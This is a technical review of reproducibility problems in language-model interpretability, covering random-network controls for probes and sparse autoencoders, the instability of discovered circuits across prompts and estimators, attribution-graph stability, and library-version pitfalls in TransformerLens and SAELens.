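A finding can repeat perfectly because the method would produce it for almost any network. Repeating the analysis won't reveal this, because the cause is present in every run. To detect it, researchers have to apply the same method to something that lacks the property they are looking for and see whether the finding disappears.

The best-known warning comes from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many spots separately without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 independent tests on pure noise give 50 false positives on average. Rerunning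 the analysis on the same scan would have produced the same false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a harder version of this problem. Correcting for the number of tests removes the salmon result, but it doesn't help when a random network gives results well above chance. The paper proposes testing each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis, for example that a network with the same architecture and random weights would give the same result.

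### Testing a finding against random networks

The test runs the whole method on the trained network and on *B* random ones. If the trained network scores *T* and random network *b* scores *T<sub>b</sub>*, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for significance at the 5% level.

Méloux and colleagues applied this to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative much better than guessing. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. At the 5% level, this means that at each layer, probes on at least five of the copies did at least as well as the probe on the trained model. When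 the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

A third test checked whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and only the later layers were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers explained clearly more. A comparison with guessing would have attributed to the layers the geographic information already in the embeddings.

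### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on SAEs. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each:

- **Initial weights.** This is the model as it was before any training.
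- **New random weights.** Each weight matrix has the same mean and variance as in the trained model.
- **New random weights with the trained embeddings.** Only the rest of the model is random.

They also included a noise control that replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random numbers, so the same word had a different vector every time it appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features per dictionary and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. The score is the chance that the scorer rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

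Heap and colleagues also measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens in its strongest examples. This token entropy is 0 if the feature fires on only one token. They print two randomly chosen features per layer for Pythia-6.9B, and those from layers 0 to 16 average as follows:

| Subject model | Fuzzing score | Token entropy, layers 0–8 | Token entropy, layers 12–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
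| Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Ten features per row are too few to show whether the gap between 0.92 and 0.83 is real. The entropies follow the trend in the full data, where features of the trained model become less tied to single tokens in later layers and those of random models do not. In layer 16, for example, a feature of the random model fires on the word "record", while a feature of the trained model fires on many different numbers, such as those in street addresses. Their fuzzing scores are nearly the same, at 0.969 and 0.957 respectively.

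### SAEs with frozen random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained subject model and makes part of the SAE random instead. With a frozen decoder, the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, so the SAE can learn only when to use them. With a frozen encoder, the firing directions stay random, and the SAE learns only thresholds and decoder vectors. With a soft-frozen decoder, the decoder vectors can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

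Korznikov and colleagues based the soft-frozen version on an observation from one training run. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most decoder vectors had barely changed direction. They suspected that SAEs might do well on standard tests without learning many new directions.

The table shows their results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 features active per token. Probing here means classifying texts using a single feature. Editing means changing one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts about it.

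| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, vectors drawn to resemble activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random vectors | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
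| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each dictionary, then used each description to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. The interpretability score based on these predictions averaged 0.88 for the soft-frozen dictionary and 0.90 for the fully trained one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on all four tests. Their summary compares the fully trained SAEs, which score 0.72 on both probing and editing, with a frozen-decoder baseline for probing (0.69) and a soft-frozen one for editing (0.73). The fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds per setting, the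 lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the baselines are equally good.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting vector can have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting vector. The best of 73,728 random vectors would reach only about 0.1 with a given direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that a soft-frozen vector could point exactly at a given real feature, but partial alignment may be enough for these tests, especially since the encoder can train freely. The frozen decoders are a cleaner control, and they reconstruct much worse. The better version of them still starts with some information about the subject model, because its vectors are drawn with the covariance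 of real activations.

The editing scores need their own baseline. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and classified texts at chance level, but it scored 0.485 for editing, and the fully trained version scored 0.527. Both scores are close to 0.5, so the test provides very little information about either dictionary. The score of 0.72 for layer 12 of Gemma is more informative because it is well above 0.5.

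Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE reconstructed the activations well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but missed most of the features. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

These controls take more compute than random copies for a probe because each one requires training a new dictionary, which took about 12 hours on one high-end GPU. At that rate, 20 random baselines for a significance test on a single layer would take ten days.

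### Seed stability on an untrained model

Neither study compares dictionaries across seeds to see which features recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for a randomly initialised GPT-2, using the same architecture and SAE settings as for the trained model. About half of the features were stable on the trained GPT-2, but that share fell sharply on the random one, where most features were unstable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Explanations of these features could still get high detection scores.

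A feature that fires only on the word "record" is easy to describe, so it can get a high explanation score whatever the subject model has learned. Being easy to describe doesn't help a feature pass a seed stability test, which checks whether another run would find the same direction.

The size of the dictionary may partly explain the collapse. It had 16,384 features, too few to give each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary its own. If a random network encodes little except token identity, the SAE's starting weights may decide which tokens get a feature. A larger dictionary might then be more stable even on a random model. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test this, so a high stable share alone shouldn't count as proof that the subject model has learned something.

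A seed-stability test should also detect soft-frozen decoders. Suppose two runs with different seeds each turn a vector as far as allowed towards the same real feature. Because the starting vectors are almost at right angles, the resulting vectors have a cosine with each other of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. A dictionary could therefore fail the seed-stability test even if it does well in the editing test.

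The controls rule out different explanations for a good result:

| Control | What is random | What a clear lead over the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise control | the vector for each token | the explainer and scorer give high scores to anything |
| Random weights | the whole subject model | text and architecture are enough to produce the result |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | the layers after the embeddings | the embeddings already contain the result |
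| Frozen decoder | the directions in the dictionary | any directions would do, given a trained encoder |
| Frozen encoder | the directions that make features fire | any firing directions would do, given a trained decoder |
| Seed stability on a random model | the subject model and the SAE's starting weights | the matching procedure finds stable features in any network |

### Do the controls show that the features are meaningless?

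One reply, which Heap and colleagues make themselves, is that random networks keep some structure from their input, so an SAE has something real to find. If an input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of strengths and *D* holds the feature vectors, a random matrix *W* turns it into *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the vectors but leaves *z* the same. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, so this is only a partial explanation. In the same paper's toy experiments, a small random network made even unstructured input look sparser.

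The noise control supports this reply. Scores stayed high with random embeddings as long as each token kept the same vector, and fell to chance when the vector changed each time the token appeared. Board games differ from text because a concept such as a fork in chess need not be rare or tied to one input symbol. Heap and colleagues report that earlier work on board games found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. The reply explains why the scores are high, but it also confirms that they can reflect the text alone.

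Another reply, that token-level features are real but simple, is right about the "record" feature, whose explanation names the word it fires on. The trained model's early layers also have many such features. In the random models, explanations got worse as features fired on a wider variety of tokens, whereas some features of the trained model fired on a wide variety of tokens and still had high-scoring explanations. A claim that a model has learned an abstract concept therefore needs evidence that the feature responds to the concept when it is expressed in different words.

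Some explanations score highly even though they are wrong. One feature of the random Pythia-6.9B fires in words such as "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted" in all five printed examples. Its explanation is about the token "ol", yet it scored 0.926. This example fits a report by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but blamed them partly on the scoring pipeline. Gerasimov and colleagues also found high scores on a random model with a different test, scorer and subject model, so the problem isn't confined to one pipeline.

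The last reply is that a weak metric doesn't show that the features are worthless. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both say this about their own results. Some metrics are weak, and Chanin advises against using two benchmarks, SCR and TPP, to evaluate SAEs. Other measurements do separate learned features from the controls. Trained SAEs reconstruct better than frozen ones, trained subject models yield features that span many tokens, and about half of the features found in the trained GPT-2 reappear in nearly every run. Deleting those stable features also harms the model's predictions. This is evidence that SAEs pick up something the model has learned, but it applies to dictionaries or large groups of features, so a claim about one feature still needs its own control.

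## Whether the same circuit is found again

To explain how a model carries out a task, researchers look for a circuit, the small set of components and connections responsible for it. The search doesn't need an SAE, but its result can vary with the prompts, how researchers alter them, the estimation method and the cut-off for what to keep.

### Measuring the effect of each connection

A common test task is indirect object identification. Given "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". In an altered prompt, Carl gives the book, so the sentence no longer favours Anna over Ben. The search then works as follows:

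1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but replace what one component sends to another with its value from the altered prompt.
3. Measure how much this changes the model's preference for "Anna" over "Ben".
4. Repeat this for every connection and many prompts, and average the effects.
5. Keep the connections with the largest average effects.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the importance score of a connection, or edge, *e* as

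$$S(e,x,x') = Y\big(x,\,a_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x,\,a_e(x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original prompt, *x'* the altered one, *a<sub>e</sub>* the activation the edge carries, and *Y* the model's preference for the right answer. Computing this exactly takes two runs for each edge on each prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 prompts would require about 65 million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the score from a gradient, the rate at which *Y* changes with the activation:

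$$S \approx \big(a_e(x') - a_e(x)\big)\cdot\nabla_{a_e}Y(x)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every edge. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the two prompts, so EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several steps between them.

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is again the Jaccard index, here the number of edges they share divided by the number in at least one of them. If each circuit has 20 edges, an index of 0.8 means they share about 18, 0.56 means about 14, and 0.1 means about four.

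### A small change near the cut-off

Suppose the method keeps three edges, and two samples of prompts give these average effects:

| Edge | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.31 |

No average changes by more than 0.01, but D replaces C, so the Jaccard index between the two circuits is only 2/4 = 0.5. Circuit-finding programs may also remove disconnected edges. If edge B carries the output of a component whose only input comes through C, losing C removes B as well. The circuits are then A, B, C and A, D, and the index falls to 1/4.

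Reliably ranking edges with such similar effects takes many prompts. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation across prompts equal to its mean, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, while the effects of C and D differ by only about 3%.

### Changing the prompts or the settings

Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification and for Greater-Than, a task in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often close to half its mean. For EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. The variation in exact effects reflects real differences in how much an edge matters from prompt to prompt, and EAP adds estimation noise.

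They then used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. A third task, subject–verb agreement, required the model to choose between singular and plural verbs. For bootstrap resampling, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the prompts each time. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts, but did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. The last column below therefore averages only the five combinations of model and task that they tested in all three ways:

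| Change | Published mean overlap | Mean over the same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The published bootstrap average includes a score of 1.00 for GPT-2 on subject–verb agreement, where the circuit was a single edge. Under bootstrapping, no other combination of model and task reached 0.8, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

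Surprisingly, resampling prompts changed circuits more than rewording them did. On indirect object identification, the Llama circuits had a circuit error of 0.66 to 0.69 with resampled prompts (bootstrapping), meaning they disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts. With reworded prompts, the error was only 0.16 to 0.18. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the experiments probably differed in other ways too, and these averages don't show that rewording is harmless.

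Changing the method can replace most of a circuit without changing its error much. For Greater-Than in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one version of EAP-IG found 28 edges with an error of 0.19. Another version, which averaged by the median and took replacement activations from altered prompts instead of using a mean activation, found 10 edges with an error of 0.20. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size, since circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't overlap by more than 0.36.

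On indirect object identification, two circuits found with different estimators and different averaging rules had nine and six edges and shared only one, an overlap of 0.071. Both circuits had an error of 0.69, so neither explained the model's behaviour well.

Some edges are found much more consistently than the circuits they belong to. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, including the connection from feed-forward block 10 to the output, which appeared in 92%.

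### Better estimates and different sentence templates

If the instability comes from estimation noise, a better estimator should reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP). Like EAP-IG, it moves from one input to the other in *K* steps, but it weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step:

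$$\text{EAP-IG}=\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\cdot\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k,\qquad \text{CEAP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\cdot(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Here *a<sub>k</sub>* is the edge's activation after *k* steps and *g<sub>k</sub>* is the gradient at that point. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays at 1, while the gradients are 3 and 1. EAP-IG gives 1 × (3 + 1)/2 = 2. CEAP gives 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3, because the activation doesn't change in the second step and so the second gradient is multiplied by zero.

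Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by their true effects, while EAP-IG can rank them wrongly. They tested both methods on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, using four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. Across samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. The gain was mainly in repeatability, since CEAP's circuits did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better.

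CEAP does not remove the differences between circuits found with different sentence templates, the patterns from which researchers generate prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also differed by template on the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

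A circuit found on one prompt can fail on another. A 712-edge circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had an overlap of only 0.126 with a 754-edge circuit for "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model's preference for the right verb form, measured as a difference in probability, was 0.12. It fell to 0.07 with that prompt's own circuit and to −0.22 with the other prompt's circuit, which means the model then favoured the wrong form. The two prompts also require opposite verb forms (plural and singular), so the difference in template may not be the only reason for the failure.

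Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to have few non-zero weights, hoping that sparsity might force one circuit to serve all templates, but it did not. On one coding task, the average overlap between templates was 0.37 in a dense model and 0.31 in a sparse model with similar training success. On another, it was 0.39 in both.

These results are compatible with the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing, because Méloux and colleagues averaged effects over a dataset and Wu and colleagues looked at individual prompts. Suppose one template uses edges A and B, and another uses C and D. The circuits for two prompts from different templates then share no edges. But over an even mix of the templates, each edge has half the average effect it has on its own template, and every new dataset with the same mix produces the same four-edge circuit, although any single prompt uses only two of those edges.

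For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues' default method also kept far fewer edges (about 20) than Wu and colleagues did (6,000). Several templates could share their strongest edges but differ in thousands of weaker ones. In addition, Wu and colleagues' clearest case is subject–verb agreement, the task without a paraphrase test. Finding one circuit per template and testing each circuit on the other templates would show whether a circuit describes the whole task or only a particular mix of sentences.

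### Noise, real differences and interchangeable circuits

Low overlap can have at least three causes, which call for different tests:

| Cause | What happens with more prompts | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the estimated effects | circuits become more alike | resample prompts and compute exact effects for edges near the cut-off |
| The model works differently on different inputs | circuits for those inputs stay different | find separate circuits and swap them between inputs |
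| Several circuits explain the behaviour equally well | overlap may stay low | test each circuit on the same new prompts |

Noise partly explains why the same circuit is not always found again. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in a vision model became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found strong evidence that different circuits can work equally well. The models they studied had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, which starts with all edges and removes one whenever this changes the output by less than a threshold. They ran the search three times, each time with newly sampled sequences of words from the same frequency range. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet across five Pythia models,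 a circuit was 0.99 to 1.02 times as accurate on another sample's test data as on its own sample's test data.

They also compared circuits for rare and common words, which had different edges but mostly worked on each other's prompts. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to use two different rules and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same tests detected this difference, so the equivalence on the copying task wasn't simply a result of the tests missing distinct mechanisms.

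Two circuits with equal accuracy may still use different mechanisms, because they could fail on different prompts. In models of 160 million parameters or more, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong in 78% to 93% of cases. If their errors were independent, two circuits with an accuracy of *p* would agree in *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of cases, which is 79% to 92% for the average accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96 in those models. The observed agreement is therefore little evidence that the circuits fail on the same prompts.

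Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{observed}-p_{chance}}{1-p_{chance}}$$

Mahale varied the method, prompts and settings used to find circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, and got circuits from 7,561 combinations. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The circuits agreed on whether an answer was right in 60% of cases, but kappa was only 0.015, so this agreement was barely better than chance. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers, and the next most common was that it is in late layers.

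Differences in circuit size exaggerate the disagreement over structure. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and over a quarter had 10,000, and a 10-edge circuit can overlap with a 10,000-edge one by at most 0.1%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the share of pairs leading to different conclusions fell from 73% to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so differences in size can't explain why the circuits' correct answers were unrelated. Some circuits also barely worked, with accuracy ranging from 0.51 at some sizes to 0.95 at others.

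Both studies found that very different sets of edges can pass current tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to interchangeable routes through one mechanism, while Mahale's low kappa is evidence against treating all the circuits as interchangeable. Applying kappa to circuits of similar size and accuracy on both tasks would make the results easier to compare.

The test used can hide differences between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a core of edges common to all their input conditions in Pythia-1.4B. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, and doing so here raised the core's accuracy by 0.85 over keeping only the selected edges. Scores for single prompts can also mislead when the full model's effect is small. Wu and colleagues divide a circuit's error by the size of that effect, so an error of 0.04 becomes 0.08 if the effect is 0.5 but 4 if it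 is 0.01.

One response is to report how often each edge appears. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this across analysis settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeatedly deletes part of the data and leaves a component undecided if it doesn't appear often enough, so it doesn't have to choose between edges like C and D in the toy case. But requiring an edge to appear every time can be too strict, because if several routes are interchangeable, it can discard all of them. In Pythia-1.4B, edges found under all five input conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found under at least three recovered nearly all of it.

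### Circuits built from dictionary features

The circuits discussed so far consist of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which are parts of the subject model and so are the same in every analysis of it. Researchers can also build circuits from the features of an SAE or of a transcoder, a network that predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input through a sparse set of features. These features are easier to name than heads and blocks, but they depend on a separately trained dictionary.

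An attribution graph shows how features affect one another and the output on a particular prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds one by inserting transcoders into the model's calculations and holding some quantities fixed, so that each feature's direct effect on another is linear. It keeps at most the 7,500 most influential features, then removes weak nodes and edges to make the graph readable. Error nodes contain whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, and they have no explanation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such nodes for a related type of transcoder.

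The graph therefore depends on an unstable dictionary as well as on its own cut-offs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared pairs of transcoders trained on Gemma 3 4B with different seeds. In a dictionary of about a million features, about 22,000 (roughly 2%) had a match whose encoder and decoder cosine similarities both exceeded 0.7. The features that matter in a given graph could be more stable than average.

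Keeping the dictionary fixed avoids this problem. *CircuitSteer* (2026) redrew the examples used to find SAE feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B. Between samples, the circuits' edges overlapped by 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The steering vectors, which average the decoder vectors of each circuit's features, had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, respectively. There were only two samples per behaviour, but the result shows that an application of a circuit, such as steering, can be more repeatable than the circuit itself.

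Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, comes closest to testing what happens to a graph when the dictionary is retrained. Li trained pairs of TopK SAEs at two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, with six different initialization seeds. The graph for one prompt position is

$$W = E\,J\,D$$

The columns of *D* are the earlier SAE's decoder vectors, and the rows of *E* are the later SAE's encoder vectors. *J* describes how the layer between them transforms small changes. Each entry of *W* estimates how much one earlier feature changes the encoder's score for one later feature, before the TopK rule selects which features fire.

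If features split or combine between seeds, one-to-one matching will miss much of what the graphs share. Li therefore writes each vector in run *A* as a combination of a few vectors in run *B*, so that *D<sub>A</sub>* ≈ *D<sub>B</sub>M* and *E<sub>A</sub>* ≈ *NE<sub>B</sub>*. Substituting these gives *W<sub>A</sub>* ≈ *NW<sub>B</sub>M*, which translates one graph into the other. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for predicting an empty graph:

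| What Li reconstructs from the other seed's graph | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole graph, one-to-one matching | 0.22 |
| Whole graph, combinations of features | 0.57 |
| Connections between active features, using all features of the other run | 0.85 |
| The same connections, using only active features of the other run | 0.47 |

Much of the graph's content therefore returns after retraining, but only 20% of decoder vectors could be expressed with a single vector from the other run, so a graph with named nodes will usually look quite different. Two runs with the same starting weights but a different data order had a similar problem. Restricting the second graph to active features lowered their score by 0.34, compared with 0.38 for runs with different seeds.

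The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 comes mainly from losing features just below the TopK cut-off. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cut-off reversed 73% of the drop, while restoring a random 10% reversed 11%. The same problem arose with edges C and D in the toy example, but here it occurs within the dictionary.

The same cut-off can make a graph inaccurate even for the dictionary it was built from. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs, removing one feature changed which features fired at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, but a standard graph assumes that the active features stay the same. On one Pythia-70M pair, Li reduced the median error in predicted firing strengths from 0.739 to 0.121 by applying the TopK rule again after each predicted change. However, the corrected predictions were less accurate for the model's choice of verb form, because they left out changes in the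 part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

Li's experiment covers one layer-to-layer step in a small model. No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have retrained the dictionaries for a complete attribution graph, redrawn the graph on the same prompts and checked whether the original explanation still held. Such a test would need to compare both the names of features and the effects of removing corresponding groups of them, since one feature in the first graph may correspond to several in the second.

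## Software, numerical precision and model versions

A researcher can keep the SAE, the prompts and every seed the same and still get a different result because the software has changed. A new library version may pass different activations to the SAE, or a company may withdraw the model that wrote the explanations.

### Weights that change before the analysis starts

TransformerLens is a widely used library for reading and editing a model's activations. By default, its older loading function rewrites the model's weights to make them easier to analyse. One step, centring, takes each vector added to the residual stream and subtracts the mean of its coordinates from every coordinate. GPT-2's normalisation layers subtract this mean anyway, so centring changes its activations but not its predictions. For example, (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0), and a feature whose encoder row is (1, 0, 0) receives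 2 instead of 5.

Version 3 of TransformerLens, released in April 2026, has a new loading function that does not modify the weights. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that anyone who needs the old processing now has to request it with a separate command. In their migration guide, the developers call this the biggest behavioural change. The old function still works, so two people using the same version of the library can load GPT-2 and get different activations.

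The *Usage Guide* for SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, warns that most SAEs were trained on raw activations and that the old default of processing the model's weights may break them. The new default is safer for these SAEs, but someone rerunning an older analysis that divides the model's output score among its components may need the processed weights.

### Scaling and thresholds in SAE files

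Researchers often rescale activations before training an SAE, and anyone who uses the SAE later has to apply the same factor. Suppose someone trained an SAE on activations multiplied by 0.5 and then runs it on raw ones. A feature fires if the dot product of its encoder row with the activation, plus a bias, exceeds a threshold of 1. One token might give these values:

| Feature | Bias | Dot product, rescaled | Total, rescaled | Dot product, raw | Total, raw |
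|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 4.0 | 3.0 (fires) | 8.0 | 7.0 (fires) |
| B | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 (fires) |
| C | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 (fires) |
| D | +2 | −0.8 | 1.2 (fires) | −1.6 | 0.4 |

A and D should fire, but A, B and C fire on the raw activation. The two sets have a Jaccard index of 0.25, and A fires more than twice as strongly as it should. Comparing decoder vectors across seeds wouldn't reveal the mistake, because rescaling doesn't change their directions.

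The usual fix is to fold the factor into the SAE, which here means halving the encoder rows and doubling the decoder vectors and the decoder's bias. Raw activations then give the correct totals. But if a user who doesn't know about the folding also halves the activations, the factor applies twice. A's total then drops to 1.0, which doesn't exceed the threshold, and only D fires.

In mid-2024, SAELens kept this factor in the code that supplies activations, outside the SAE itself. According to its changelog, one update made the trainer fold the factor into the SAE at the end of training. Anyone using an SAE file from that period should check whether its weights already include the factor.

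Thresholds can also change between training and use. According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the library saves a trained BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE with fixed thresholds. A token's features then no longer depend on the other texts in the batch, but the architecture named in the file doesn't show how the SAE was trained.

Retraining from an old script is even less predictable. Version 6 of SAELens raised the default starting threshold for JumpReLU from 0.001 to 0.01. It also raised the default bandwidth, which controls how close to the threshold a value must be to affect the threshold's training, from 0.001 to 0.05. A script that doesn't specify these settings will therefore train differently. The same version removes the option to fix decoder vectors at length 1 and instead multiplies the L1 penalty by each vector's length, which serves the same purpose. But the dot product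 of two decoder vectors is no longer their cosine, so comparison code has to divide by the lengths. The migration guide doesn't measure how many features these changes would affect.

Software changes can make it impossible to reproduce the training of a published sparse autoencoder (SAE) with current code, as happened with Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Soon after the release, a reader found an error in the code for ghost gradients, an extra training signal meant to revive dead features. Bloom's follow-up experiments confirmed that the signal had not worked as intended, but found that the SAEs were still quite good. SAELens has since removed ghost gradients, so its current version can't rerun the training with or without the error. The SAEs are still usable because Bloom uploaded them again as *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted* so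 that people could load them without old code.

### The place, the tokens and the checkpoint

"Layer 8" can refer to two places in a model. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream before a block, while the Gemma Scope SAE in the SAELens guide reads it after one. Someone who assumed that both read it after the block would feed activations from one block too late into the GPT-2 SAE. Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, a later collection for Gemma 3, has SAEs for three sites, so a layer number alone doesn't identify an SAE.

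Libraries also use different names for the same point in a model. The point named `blocks.1.hook_resid_post` in TransformerLens is `transformer.h.1` in the GPT-2 code of Hugging Face's Transformers library. TransformerLens 3 adds another set of names and keeps the old ones as aliases, but Larson lists the aliases as candidates for removal in version 4.

The conversion between text and tokens can change too. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes*, from January 2026, list tokenization among the significant changes. According to a development note in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a function that turns tokens back into text behaved differently in Transformers versions 4 and 5, so the developers had to adapt their code. The note doesn't show that any published snippet changed.

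Many models also expect a special token at the start of a text. SAELens has separate settings for the token that begins each row of training text, the one that begins each document and the one that separates documents. One example in its usage guide leaves out the first token when averaging the number of active features, so an average that includes this token may not be comparable.

The subject model's name can also be ambiguous. The preferred name for GPT-2 in TransformerLens is now "openai-community/gpt2" rather than "gpt2", which identifies the source of the weights but not their revision. Some developers also publish checkpoints from throughout training. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, used such checkpoints to study how Pythia-1B distinguishes facts from other people's beliefs. Switching off one attention head cut accuracy at reporting what another person believed from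 0.86 to 0.34. Between training steps 2,000 and 143,000, the effect of switching off such heads changed along with the abilities they support. A claim about what a head does in Pythia-1B should therefore name the checkpoint.

### Rounding

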